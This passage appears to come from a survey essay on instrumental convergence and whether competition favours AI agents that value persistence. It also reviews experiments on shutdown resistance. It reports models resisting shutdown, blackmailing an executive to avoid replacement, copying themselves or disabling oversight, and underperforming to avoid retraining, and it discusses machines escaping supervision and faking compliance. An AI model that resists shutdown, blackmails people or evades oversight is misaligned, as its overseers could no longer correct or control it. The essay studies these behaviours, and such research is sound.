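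Tarsney takes a more favourable view of power-seeking than Gallow, who, by Tarsney's account, doesn't count it as a genuine convergent means. Tarsney treats self-preservation as a form of power, since an agent that is alive has at least some ability to pursue its goals. He thinks earlier theorems assume too much about the agent's environment or its goals, for instance that it adds up rewards over time. His own framework lets an agent value final outcomes in any way. The agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes, and it maximises the expected value of the outcome. To represent our ignorance of its goal, he assumes that a random goal is no more likely to favour one outcome than another, and that no range of goals is impossible.

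Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim may not help us predict much. We can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about what it wants. For example, suppose a machine can either stay under supervision, where it can choose between outcomes A and B, or try to escape. If it tries, it has a 50% chance of succeeding and being able to choose among C, D, E and F, and a 50% chance that its owners catch it and shut it down.

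Suppose first that the machine has a *treasure* goal, where one of the seven outcomes (including shutdown) is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. It should stay if the treasure is A or B, and try to escape if the treasure is C, D, E, F or, in the odd case, shutdown. Trying to escape is therefore better for five of the seven treasure goals.

If the machine instead has a *disaster* goal, one outcome is worth 0 and all the others are worth 1. For six of the seven disaster goals, it can avoid the disaster whether it stays or escapes, so it has no preference. For the seventh, where the disaster is shutdown, it should stay. Whether escape looks like the more powerful option therefore depends on whether machines tend to have treasure goals or disaster goals, and we can't learn that by counting options.

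The difficulty disappears if escape would certainly give the machine its choice of all seven outcomes, because escape would be at least as good as staying for every goal. Tarsney likewise argues that his results are more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. For a weaker agent, avoiding shutdown may be only one consideration among many, and such an agent could easily favour a safe life with few choices.

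### The timing problem

Gallow's second bias supports Bostrom's view that a rational agent will usually protect its final goal as well as its existence. Southan, Ward and Semler reject this view in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). Under their narrow idea of rationality, an agent makes a mistake only if it has a goal and fails to take the means that the goal requires.

Suppose a machine has the goal of making paperclips and makes them all morning. At noon it changes its goal to making staples, which it does all afternoon. It seems never to have neglected a goal it had at the time, because it stopped making paperclips only when that was no longer its goal. Similarly, someone who loses interest in stamps and stops collecting them hasn't been irrational.

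A natural reply is that the machine may have made a mistake just before noon. If it had to press a button to change its goal, it pressed the button while it still wanted paperclips. Suppose it expected to make 90 paperclips that afternoon if it left the button alone and none if it pressed it. Pressing was then a bad choice by the goal it had at the time. If the goal was going to fade on its own, and the machine could easily have prevented this, failing to do so was also a mistake. The original argument works better for changes that an agent couldn't foresee or prevent, like many changes in what people enjoy.

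This argument may also cover more cases than it should. A chess robot that lets its owner unplug it has no goals afterwards, so it can't neglect one later. If this is enough to excuse a machine that abandons its goal, it seems to excuse the robot too, and then rationality wouldn't require an agent to avoid even the most pointless death.

Another reply is about the standard an agent uses to judge its future. Let V0 be the agent's current goal and Vt its goal at a later time t.

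fixed standard: the sum, over all future times t, of V0(what happens at t)

moving standard: the sum, over all future times t, of Vt(what happens at t)

An agent with the fixed standard has a reason to protect its present goal. An agent with the moving standard instead has a reason to adopt whatever goal is easiest to satisfy, such as keeping everything exactly as it is. Anyone who wanted a machine to finish a long project would probably avoid building an agent like that. Southan, Ward and Semler can accept this, because they deny only that rationality *by itself* requires an agent to preserve its goal. The fixed standard is part of what an agent wants, and an equally intelligent agent might lack it.

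The dispute affects survival too, because surviving helps an agent achieve its present goal only if it keeps that goal, or at least doesn't start working against it. A paperclip machine that can't stop its owners from reprogramming it to melt 500 existing paperclips has a reason to want them to switch it off instead. Other changes may be worth accepting, as they were for Häggström's captured paperclip maximiser. Omohundro similarly expects a system facing destruction in war to accept new goals that keep some of its old ones.

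### Minds as a means

A more recent argument is that most goals would also lead an agent to produce intelligence. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible to last must prepare for dangers it can't foresee, perhaps including rivals from another star, because paperclips can't respond to threats themselves. Flexible intelligence is the best preparation, and one central mind wouldn't be enough. A factory near Neptune would have to wait about eight hours for a reply from Earth, and one at the nearest star more than eight years, so each needs a mind nearby that can decide for itself. The minds would probably differ too, because conditions would vary from place to place and giving every mind every skill would be wasteful. If this is right, agents with very different final goals would fill space with many individual intelligences.

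This is a reasonable prediction about an agent that wants to control a large region for a long time and expects trouble. It is less convincing for one with a small or short-lived goal. Even an ambitious agent would have a reason to hold back, because each distant mind might stop caring about paperclips and become one of the dangers. We can also infer little from the argument about what life would be like for these minds. They could be miserable and still do their job, provided that misery didn't make them worse at it.

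Agents that share a means can still want different things, so a defender of the persistence thesis can't use the argument to show that all intelligent agents have the same final goal. Suppose building each guard station and a mind to run it takes metal that would otherwise make 1,000 paperclips. The first station would save 5,000 paperclips from expected dangers, the second 1,500 and the third 400. A paperclip maximiser would build two stations and stop, because the metal for the third would make more paperclips than the station would save. An agent that valued minds for their own sake might build the third and more after it.

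If a staple maximiser settled nearby and built its own stations for the same reason, the two agents would have the same means but want the same metal for different things. Each would melt the other's stations if it could do so safely. If the paperclip maximiser became certain that no dangers remained, it would also melt its own two stations and make another 2,000 paperclips.

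## Whether competition would leave only agents that value persistence

According to the argument from selection, an intelligence can start with any final goal, but agents that want anything besides their own continuation will lose to agents that don't. For example, the paperclip maximiser and the staple maximiser want the same metal, so one of them may eventually drive out the other. A third machine that made neither product and put all its metal into growth might then drive out the winner.

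### A pencil on its point

Berglas (2014), in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, imagines several superintelligent paperclip makers. Through an accident or programming error, one of them loses its interest in paperclips and keeps only the goal of existing. It no longer uses any resources to make paperclips, so it gradually becomes better at existing than the others and displaces them. Berglas compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. A careful person can keep the pencil balanced for some time, but sooner or later a draught will knock it over, and it won't get up again by itself.

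In 1967 Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the RNA of a virus with the enzyme that copies it, and repeatedly moved a sample to a fresh test tube. The RNA no longer had to infect bacteria, so the genes for infection were useless, and shorter strands took less time to copy. After 74 transfers the strands had lost 83 per cent of their original length. If the goal of making paperclips is a similar burden, we should expect selection to remove it.

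Berglas also makes the stronger claim that existence is already the only final goal of every agent. On this view, a paperclip machine makes paperclips because its owners would otherwise switch it off, much as an apple tree produces apples because people look after trees that do. But he can't easily combine this with the story of the accident, because if all the machines already wanted only to exist, none of them would have had another goal to lose. One of his readers suggested that the argument shows only that artificial agents will come to value survival at least as a minimum, given plenty of time and if nothing else interferes. They might still value other things, as people do.

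### Persistence or intelligence

Nick Land expects competition to favor agents that value intelligence rather than persistence. Pollack quotes his claim that nature has never produced a final value "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". That is, every final goal in nature, such as satisfying a sweet tooth, began as a means to something else. Land thinks intelligence is the most important means because it improves all the others.

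*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, develops this view. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, that such a machine can pursue science and computing power as means, and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. But it argues that the maximiser would have to make efforts that a rival that simply wanted to become more intelligent could avoid. The maximiser would have to keep its idea of a paperclip intact while its picture of the world changed, go on valuing paperclips after learning that it did so only by an accident of training, and refuse changes to itself that would make it more competitive.

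The author argues that intelligence is useful everywhere, while a claw is useful only in certain ways of life, and that goals tend to broaden as intelligence grows. Our ancestors' urge to explore the next valley has become an urge to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang. But the author also mentions that people ruin their lives over chess. Human history therefore suggests that intelligent creatures acquire new goals, but gives little reason to think those goals converge on intelligence or survival.

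Valuing intelligence is also different from valuing persistence. Suppose someone offers to replace a machine with a more intelligent one that will keep none of its code or memories. The machine should accept if its only final goal is more intelligence in the world, but refuse if it wants to persist. A machine that wants to persist might prefer a safe, well-supplied place where it doesn't need to think. A young sea squirt uses a simple brain to find a place to settle and breaks down most of that brain after attaching itself to a rock, yet sea squirts have continued to survive and reproduce.

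### What selection needs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies three conditions for natural selection to AI. The members of a population have to vary, later members have to resemble earlier ones, and some variants have to spread faster than others. He expects many different AIs rather than one, because armies, companies and private users want different things. New AIs resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs, and the resemblance might persist even if developers trained each system from scratch. People also copy or imitate some systems more than others. Web browsers have evolved in roughly this way. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft built a replacement on the same underlying technology as Chrome, a rival browser.

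Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, by which he means that they will behave in ways that spread their own information at others' expense. He says they need not intend to maximise their fitness, any more than lions do. His argument therefore supports a prediction about how AIs will behave, whereas the persistence thesis is about what agents want for its own sake.

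We can estimate how quickly selection would act on final goals with a simple model. Suppose 1 per cent of the agents in a large population value persistence for its own sake, and the rest have other final goals. Each generation, the first group grows by a factor of 1 + s relative to the second. The odds that a randomly chosen agent values persistence are then

odds after t generations = (1/99) × (1 + s)^t

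Growing from 1 to 99 per cent of the population means raising the odds from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. This takes ln(9,801)/ln(1 + s) generations.

| Advantage per generation | Generations to go from 1% to 99% | If a generation takes three months | If a generation takes one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 920 | 230 years | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | About 9,200 | 2,300 years | 6 days |
| None | No trend, only chance | – | – |

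*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) assumes that current systems go through a cycle of training and deployment in three months to about a year. Hendrycks imagines future AIs that rewrite themselves so quickly that several generations pass within minutes. The same small advantage could therefore be decisive within a day or make no difference in the lifetime of anyone alive today.

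Berglas's story starts with a single machine, whose line could easily die out by chance. In a large population where the number of copies each agent leaves varies at random, a lone agent with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of founding a lasting lineage. But if such agents kept arising by accident, one would eventually succeed.

### Errors and designed successors

Even a goal with an advantage doesn't have to take over completely. Suppose copying errors turn 0.1 per cent of the persistence-valuers' offspring to other goals each generation, and no errors go the other way. If p is the share of agents that value persistence, and they have a 1 per cent advantage, the share stops changing when

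1 + 0.01p = 1.01 × 0.999

This gives a p of about 0.9, so about 10 per cent of agents would always have other goals. At an error rate of 1 per cent, agents that value persistence would slowly disappear, because their offspring would end up with other goals slightly faster than their advantage could replace them.

These errors happen blindly, but an AI that designs its successors could change their goals deliberately. We can see why this matters from the Price equation, which Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives for biological evolution. It divides the change in any trait's average into two parts:

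change in average = effect of selection + average change between parent and offspring

Suppose half the agents value persistence and have a 1 per cent reproductive advantage. Selection adds about 0.25 percentage points to their share in a generation. But if they give 1 per cent of their offspring some other goal because they see a use for it, that subtracts about 0.5 points, so their share falls by about 0.25 points even though selection favours them.

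In biology, mutations are mostly small and random, so selection can often outweigh them. Self-designing AIs could change far more in a single generation, so Harris models their designs as a tree in which each program leads to new programs and never back to an old one. In his simplest example, each program designs only one successor. The programs could then become steadily less fit until one could not reproduce, because selection would have no better variant to favor.

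Harris shows that fitness reaches the highest available level if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. But we can't infer from this which goal the fittest AI will have. In his model, people decide how much computing power each AI's descendants receive, so if people want paperclips, the fittest AI may be the one that is best at making them.

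A goal can also win because it is hard to corrupt. Harris describes a biological effect called *survival of the flattest*, in which organisms with modest fitness outlast fitter ones because mutations do their offspring less harm. Experiments on viruses have confirmed it. The same could happen with goals. Suppose agents that value persistence multiply 1 per cent faster than paperclip makers but lose their goal in 2 per cent of copies, while paperclip makers never lose theirs. The ratio of persistence-valuers to paperclip makers then falls by about 1 per cent each generation, because 1.01 × 0.98 is about 0.99.

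### What another goal costs

All this assumes that agents that value persistence have an advantage. Berglas thinks they do because making paperclips uses up resources. Suppose a machine's resources grow by 10 per cent a generation if it reinvests everything, but a paperclip maker spends a tenth of that growth on paperclips. Its resources grow by only 9 per cent, so a rival that makes no paperclips gains about 0.9 per cent on it each generation.

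A patient paperclip maker wouldn't do this. If it has metal for 1,000 paperclips, it can make them now, or reinvest the metal and have enough for 1,100 a generation later. Suppose it values a paperclip a generation from now at 95 per cent of one today. The 1,100 later paperclips are worth as much to it as 1,045 today, so it waits. A generation later it faces the same choice and waits again. If it valued later paperclips at only 85 per cent, the 1,100 would be worth as much as 935 today, and it would make the 1,000 now.

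One of Berglas's readers argued that such a race may depend more on patience than on final goals. A machine that wanted power quickly might accept a 25 per cent chance of total power today over a 50 per cent chance tomorrow. It could lose to a paperclip maker willing to wait a century.

If the competition never ended, a patient paperclip maker might never make a paperclip. It would gather metal, repair itself and fight off rivals, just as a machine that valued persistence for its own sake would. Selection would not favour either machine, because both would be equally successful. Chance might still remove one type, but a goal held by 1 per cent of the population would have only a 1 per cent chance of eventually taking over. Competition could therefore produce a world in which every machine behaved as though survival were its final goal while most of them had a different one. We might discover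 this only if the competition ended and they began to pursue their other goals.

The best reply is that the two kinds of machine would sometimes behave differently. A paperclip maker might find a way to turn itself and everything it owned into paperclips at once, and judge this better than continuing to exist. A persistence-valuer would refuse. If one paperclip maker in a thousand disappeared this way each generation, the persistence-valuers would have a 0.1 per cent advantage and need about 9,200 generations to take over. Even if none did this, a paperclip maker might use more effort than its rivals because it had to work out how each step served a distant goal.

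The Arbital article on instrumental goals argued that an agent could cope with this extra work even if it added 5 per cent to the total. But the agent might still lose a long competition. If the extra work reduced a machine's growth from 10 per cent to 9.5 per cent per generation, a rival without it could go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 2,000 generations. A paperclip maker could reduce the extra work by learning habits such as gathering metal and checking only occasionally that they still led to paperclips. If it checked one step in a hundred, and the lost growth fell in proportion, the takeover would need about 200,000 generations.

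This partly supports Land's view that means become ends, since a habit that an agent never checks is hard to distinguish from a final goal. But an animal or machine could acquire many such habits. It might come to value metal, safety and new information for their own sake, as well as paperclips, and selection wouldn't have to reduce these to one goal.

### Valuing the wrong kind of persistence

Valuing one's own survival as an end in itself can also be a disadvantage. Suppose each machine can hand its factory to a new design that grows 1 per cent faster, but only if the old machine is then scrapped. As with the earlier offer of erasure, a machine that puts its own survival above everything else refuses, while one that only wants paperclips accepts if the new design will also make them. A lineage that accepted the better design and started with 1 per cent of the population would have 99 per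 cent after about 920 generations.

Berglas recognises this problem, saying that when an AI reprograms itself, the change is arguably suicide from the old version's point of view. He still expects self-improving AIs to displace the rest, so by his account, competition would remove machines that refused to change. The surviving machines might care about their lineage or a project that their successors would continue, or they might just like improving things.

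He also doubts that we could count such machines. He imagines three AIs, Alice, Bob and Carol, which swap parts until they are nearly the same. Alice then keeps a new component secret in order to dominate the others, but Bob and Carol defeat her, take over her computers and copy the component into themselves, so it keeps running after she has lost. Berglas compares this to bacteria that pass on small rings of DNA called plasmids, even though doing so sometimes harms them.

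If components are what persist, the winner of the competition could be an excellent program for proving theorems. Every surviving AI might use a copy of it, but the program itself need not have a goal. Those AIs could have any goals that didn't stop them from copying good software.

### When people do the selecting

For now, people decide which AI systems to run, and they may prefer systems that don't try to keep themselves running. People have copied the command that lists the files in a folder to an enormous number of computers because it does its job in a fraction of a second and then stops. The command isn't an intelligent agent, but customers could prefer intelligent agents for the same reason. If in each generation they renewed every agent that accepts being switched off but only 98 per cent of those that resist, resisting agents would fall from 99 per cent of the population to 1 per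 cent in about 455 generations.

People could also affect selection by choosing which AIs to restore after a failure. Lo and Zhao model this using AI *lineages*, groups of copies that share the same underlying model and infrastructure, so a single failure can affect all of them. Each copy either spends all its resources on replication or gives up some of them to provide a service to people. After a failure, people may restore the copies that helped them. Lo and Zhao find that selection can favour helping even when it slows a lineage's normal growth.

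Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of such a failure in each generation, and helping costs a copy 10 per cent of its resources. If people restore only copies that have helped, and the lineage can't restore itself, the share of copies that help in the most successful lineage is

best share = chance of failure / cost of helping = 0.02/0.10 = 20%

In a normal generation, this lineage grows 2 per cent less than one in which nobody helps, but comparing the two then would point to the wrong winner, because the first failure wipes out the lineage that gives no help. That lineage's chance of getting through 920 generations without a failure is about 1 in 120 million.

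The best share falls to about 8 per cent if people wrongly restore a tenth of the copies that didn't help and overlook a tenth of those that did. If people judge perfectly but the lineage can restore itself a tenth as well as people can, the share is about 10 per cent. If both problems occur, the share is zero. These results fit Berglas's prediction that pointless goals will disappear "once people are no longer in control" of the AI, but they show how much his argument depends on that condition.

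The model doesn't establish these copies' final goal. They don't reason about restoration, and a copy that helped because it liked people would do as well as one that helped in order to be rescued. A defender of the persistence thesis could say that the copies help people only as a means to the survival of their lineage. That is a good explanation of why the helpful lineage remains, but it doesn't show what each copy values for its own sake.

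People may also select for something they don't want. Harris shows that if an AI gains extra resources by deceiving the people who judge it, selection will favour deception as well as real ability. Lo and Zhao find that when evaluation is imperfect, harsh penalties can favour AIs that only appear to comply or that evade control. Under such a system, an agent could do well by pretending not to mind being switched off, whether it wanted to survive or to make paperclips.

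### Copying a goal exactly

Selection can't replace one goal with another if every copy has the same goal. Organisms can't prevent mutation completely, but a computer can check a copy against the original. One of Berglas's readers suggested that a paperclip maker could store its code on several synchronised hard drives.

Suppose that each time a machine copies its goal, the goal has a one-in-a-million chance of changing. A trillion copies would then include about a million changed goals. If the machine instead makes three independent copies each time and uses the version that at least two of them share, the chance of a wrong result is at most about 3 × (1/1,000,000)^2. Repeating this a trillion times would produce, on average, at most about three changed goals, and most changes would probably break the machine instead of making it value its own existence.

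This objection is strong against Berglas's accident but weaker against selection in general. Different makers may give their machines different goals from the start, and some may choose persistence. A machine could also copy its goal perfectly and then change how it understands the goal as it learns, which is the difficulty behind Taylor's obliqueness thesis.

A machine can use its own judgement to counter some of this drift. Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, in which selection acts on existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which successors inherit what earlier systems learned, and from evolution that the agents direct themselves. A paperclip maker that directs its own evolution can reject successors that don't care about paperclips, even if they would be slightly more competitive. Being this strict might make it lose to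 a competitor, but only if it has one.

### One agent that wins early

A paperclip maker might have no such rival. With a long enough head start, it can prevent others from becoming dangerous. Another of Berglas's readers argued that it would destroy machines with competing goals while they were young, because this would lead to more paperclips in the end. Selection might have had little effect by then. Agents that start as 1 per cent of the population and grow 1 per cent faster than the rest each generation still make up less than 3 per cent after 100 generations.

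A reader made the same point by comparing two AIs. If we met one that had crossed the universe to reach us, we could assume that some kind of selection had shaped it. But if we had just built one without really knowing what we were doing, it might do almost anything, because selection wouldn't have had time to shape it.

Berglas agrees that natural selection wouldn't apply to a single AI without competitors, but he thinks it would soon break up, because it would run on many computers and any part that began to improve itself would come to dominate the rest. Our bodies face a similar danger from cancer. Large animals have far more cells that could become cancerous, but many live a long time because they have good defences. Elephants, for example, have about 20 copies of a gene that helps stop damaged cells from dividing, while humans have one.

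Such defences use resources, which might be fatal to an agent with closely matched rivals. A dominant AI could spare the resources. If it spent a tenth of its growth on keeping its parts in order, it would grow by 9 per cent instead of 10 per cent, with no rival to overtake it.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* acknowledges that this is the strongest objection to its argument. Its author replies that a dominant AI would still need intelligence to maintain itself, police its descendants and anticipate threats it couldn't fully model. This seems right, but the AI could value intelligence only as a means to keeping its paperclips safe. The author also finds it contradictory that a machine could be reflective enough to conquer everyone else without noticing that its goal was an accident of training. But the machine could notice this and still pursue the goal, just as most people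 still eat sugar after learning why they like it.

A goal might also become fixed without any agent outcompeting the others. One reader pointed out that if an AI doesn't protect its goal, the goal will keep changing until the AI happens to acquire one it does protect. Suppose an AI's goal changes once every 100 generations on average, and one in ten new goals leads it to prevent further changes. It will settle after about 1,000 generations on average, roughly as long as a 1 per cent advantage takes to transform a population. The goal it settles on could be almost anything. Another reader objected that if survival requires constant adaptation, an AI with precisely fixed values may not last. That would favour flexible goals, but "make whatever people enjoy most" is as flexible as "survive".

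### Ants and self-copying programs

Another objection to Land's prediction that intelligence will win comes from a commenter on the 2026 post, who pointed out that ants are very successful because they fit their surroundings well. Small programs could do even better, since they could replicate using very few resources and copy useful abilities from one another far more reliably than animals can through DNA. Huge numbers of simple, varied agents might then outcompete a few brilliant ones.

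The post's author answered that ants aren't competing with us for control of the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. The second claim is optimistic. The United States began a campaign to eradicate imported fire ants in the 1950s and used a great deal of insecticide over many years, but it still has the ants. The first claim is more reasonable, but it limits the prediction to agents that compete for control of the universe. In other contests, being small and reproducing quickly may be more useful than being clever.

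Experiments with artificial life show this on a small scale. Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a simulated world of computer programs that copied themselves and sometimes made errors. His original program had 80 instructions. Parasites with only 45 soon appeared, which had lost the instructions for copying and used those of their neighbours. Shorter programs took less time to copy, which gave them an advantage in Tierra that they might not have elsewhere. But the parasites' success shows that competition can favour a simpler program over a more capable one.

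Ray wrote the first self-copying program himself. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues showed in *Computational Life* (2024) that such programs can arise from random data. They started with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each. The computer repeatedly joined two strings, ran them as a single program that could rewrite its own text, and separated them. The researchers set no objective and gave no reward for copying. Yet in about 40 per cent of runs, self-copying programs appeared and spread among the strings within 16,000 rounds. They could appear even without random mutations, because the strings changed one another. The result depended on the programming language, though, and in one very minimal language the researchers found no self-copying programs.

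Once a self-copying string existed, it became common by making more of itself, and it kept its structure while the random strings around it disappeared. This is a very clear case of structured information persisting. But a self-copying string of 64 bytes, like a gene, doesn't want anything, so it can spread through the whole soup without having a final goal.

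## Experiments that could separate the views, and results so far

A self-copying string has no goals to test, but an AI model that reads instructions and operates a computer may have some. Researchers can put such a model in situations where surviving and doing its assigned task require different actions. The table shows what three kinds of agent should do in four such situations, if each has only one final goal, believes what the researchers tell it and can resist.

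| Situation | Its own survival is the final goal | Preserving structured information is the final goal | The task is the final goal, and survival is a means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is finished, and someone switches the agent off | It resists | It accepts if its information is safe elsewhere | It accepts |
| A replacement would pursue the same goal at least as well | It resists | It accepts if the replacement or an archive keeps its information | It accepts if it trusts the replacement |
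| Success requires the agent's own deletion | It refuses | It accepts only if this saves more information than it destroys | It accepts |
| The agent can save only information that is useless for its task | It saves the information only if this helps it survive | It saves the information | It lets the information go |

Only the case of useless information is designed to test the wider version of the persistence thesis. Suppose the archive planner has finished its catalogue, and only a disk of old shopping lists remains in the building. An agent that wanted to preserve information for its own sake would copy the disk, while the other two agents would not, to save electricity.

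Real agents may have several final goals, so researchers would learn less from a single choice than from a series of rising offers, like those that revealed the paperclip machine's excess sacrifice. They would also have to give the agent a real opportunity to refuse. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a system can favour continuing and still not resist shutdown, because resisting also requires actions that can affect the interruption.

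*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, whose author expects competition to favour agents that value intelligence, proposes tests of how goals change over time. The author would count four results as evidence against this view: self-modifying systems keep the goals they inherited, more capable models keep their trained goals while their picture of the world changes, reflection leaves narrow goals unchanged, or agents with rigid, narrow goals routinely beat agents built to pursue intelligence. The last proposed test is whether a single dominant AI can lock in a narrow goal before any competition begins, but nobody should run this experiment.

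Researchers could test inheritance on a small scale by giving a system the goal of counting the vowels in a library, letting it rewrite its own program a hundred times, and checking whether it still counted vowels. If it had started collecting faster processors instead, they could test whether it wanted processors for their own sake by offering it one after the last book, when there was nothing left to count. If it still wanted the processor, the result would support Land's view more than the persistence thesis, unless the system would also give up processors to keep itself running.

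### Four explanations of resistance

When a model resists shutdown, survival may be a means to its task, as it was for the chess robot. The model may also be imitating human text, which is full of people fighting for their lives and fictional computers that refuse to be switched off. Or it may resist out of trained obedience, because its developers rewarded it for finishing what users ask and it treats the task as its most important instruction. Survival may also be one of its final goals.

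Changing the instructions can help separate these explanations. If researchers tell a model that shutting down matters more than the task, an obedient model should stop resisting shutdown. An agent whose only final goal is the task should keep resisting, because the new instruction doesn't help it finish. If the model is imitating human text, its behaviour should depend on the kind of scene it seems to be in. A model whose final goal is survival should still resist when the task is finished and nothing in the scene suggests a struggle.

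### Shutdown during a task

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known experiment on shutdown resistance. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and had to request each new one. Partway through, a message warned them that the next request would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

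All four explanations fit this result. Thorstad doesn't find it surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think the shutdown would do anything but interrupt it.

When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted only 2 per cent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Trained obedience explains these falls well, whereas a model that valued its own survival above everything else would have had no reason to care which instruction took priority.

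Another Palisade finding gives more support to survival as a final goal. Chin reports that models resisted shutdown more when the researchers told them they would never run again. But survival as a means could also explain the increase, because a permanent shutdown removes any chance of finishing the task later. Imitation could explain it too, because the message reads more like a death threat.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, mainly on the company's own model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times.

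| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Your next request will shut you down | 7% |
| The same, with an earlier instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The same, and allowing the shutdown matters more than the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after we wipe you | 100% |
| Shut down now that you have submitted your answers | 100% |

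These rates aren't comparable with Palisade's, because Google DeepMind counted any delay as a failure to comply, even if the model only looked around before shutting down. In the 16 per cent of runs where Gemini had permission to shut down but didn't do so immediately, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89 per cent of those runs, Gemini also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

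The researchers then gave the clearest instructions to o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, and neither resisted shutdown in over 500 runs. Both also complied every time the shutdown came after the task.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that the models put survival above everything else. They are also evidence against the idea that the maths task was their only final goal, since a model that cared only about the task would still have tried to finish it. A weak desire for survival could have gone undetected. If Gemini resisted in 0.3 per cent of runs on average, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs.

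The researchers also didn't run the most direct test of survival as a final goal, in which the task is over, deletion is permanent, and the model isn't told whether shutdown takes priority. When they threatened to wipe the model, they also said that shutdown took priority. When they let it finish the task first, they shut down only the machine it was running on, so even a model with survival as a goal might have expected to keep running elsewhere.

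In a comment on the study, one reader argued that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. The reader suggested that the models may infer that avoiding shutdown would help with many goals, but currently prioritize following explicit instructions. The reader expected training on longer tasks to strengthen this kind of reasoning. Another commenter replied that a model could infer that a particular shutdown would interrupt a particular task without having a general tendency to preserve itself. Both accounts fit the results, and in both, survival is a means to other goals.

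### Threats of replacement and retraining

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. Each model had an ordinary business goal. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs in one version.

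In that version, the company's new direction also conflicted with the goal the researchers had given the model, so the model could have been protecting its goal rather than itself. Anthropic therefore tested the two pressures separately and reported that a threat of replacement could be enough to cause blackmail without any conflict of goals. If a successor would pursue the same goal equally well, the goal gives the model no reason to prevent its replacement, unless the model doubts the successor. Obedience to the business task doesn't explain the blackmail well either. Survival is therefore more plausible as a final goal here than in the maths experiments.

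It also makes imitation more plausible, because an affair and a shutdown at five o'clock are typical of thrillers, and a thriller reader could predict what the machine will do. The researchers had also deliberately removed less harmful options. Chin reports that Claude resorted to blackmail much more often when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test. Both a model with a final goal of survival and a model continuing a story it took seriously would behave this way.

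Chin also describes a follow-up from May 2026, in which Anthropic trained Claude on examples of safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. If the models had learned to blackmail from stories, we would expect different stories to help. The result therefore favours the view that the models were imitating stories, but it doesn't exclude the alternatives, because the training could also have weakened a final goal.

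Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, varied how strongly a goal was worded. By Chin's account, it gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let the model discover that its developers planned to replace it. The model tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of runs and to disable oversight in about 5 per cent. Without the strong wording, it acted against oversight in less than 1 per cent. Strong wording could have this effect because the model protects itself or its goal as a means of achieving that goal, or because it obeys forceful instructions.

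A model might also underperform to avoid retraining. Gerson and Aditya tested this in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026). They told DeepSeek R1 that if it scored above 50 per cent on an arithmetic test, its developers would make it unlearn things instead of deploying it. R1 can score nearly 100 per cent, but it scored 50 or less in about 60 per cent of runs. When Gerson and Aditya read its reasoning, they found a motive other than self-preservation. The instructions said that the researchers wanted to find out whether they could deploy the model, and R1 often took this to mean that they wanted a low score.

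When Gerson and Aditya made the user's intention clearer, R1's rate fell to between 4 and 7 per cent, close to its normal rate of error. A similar change reduced o3's rate from 31.6 per cent to zero. They conclude that the models had misunderstood what the user wanted. That is probably the main explanation, but their changes also made the threat less prominent. One version marked the passage about consequences for models to ignore, and another moved it to a note at the end. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, on the same research programme, calls such changes the most effective way to check a suspected motive, but warns that it can be hard to tell what a change has altered.

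### Death on a grid

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) studied what models do when nobody gives them a goal. The models control characters on a 30-by-30 grid, in a simulation based on an older one called Sugarscape. Moving uses energy, and a character that runs out dies. Characters can gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill one another and take what the victim has. The instructions explain these rules but don't say that anyone should try to survive.

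In one test, two characters stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. With the added sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o attacked in 16.7 per cent of trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate stayed at 50 per cent.

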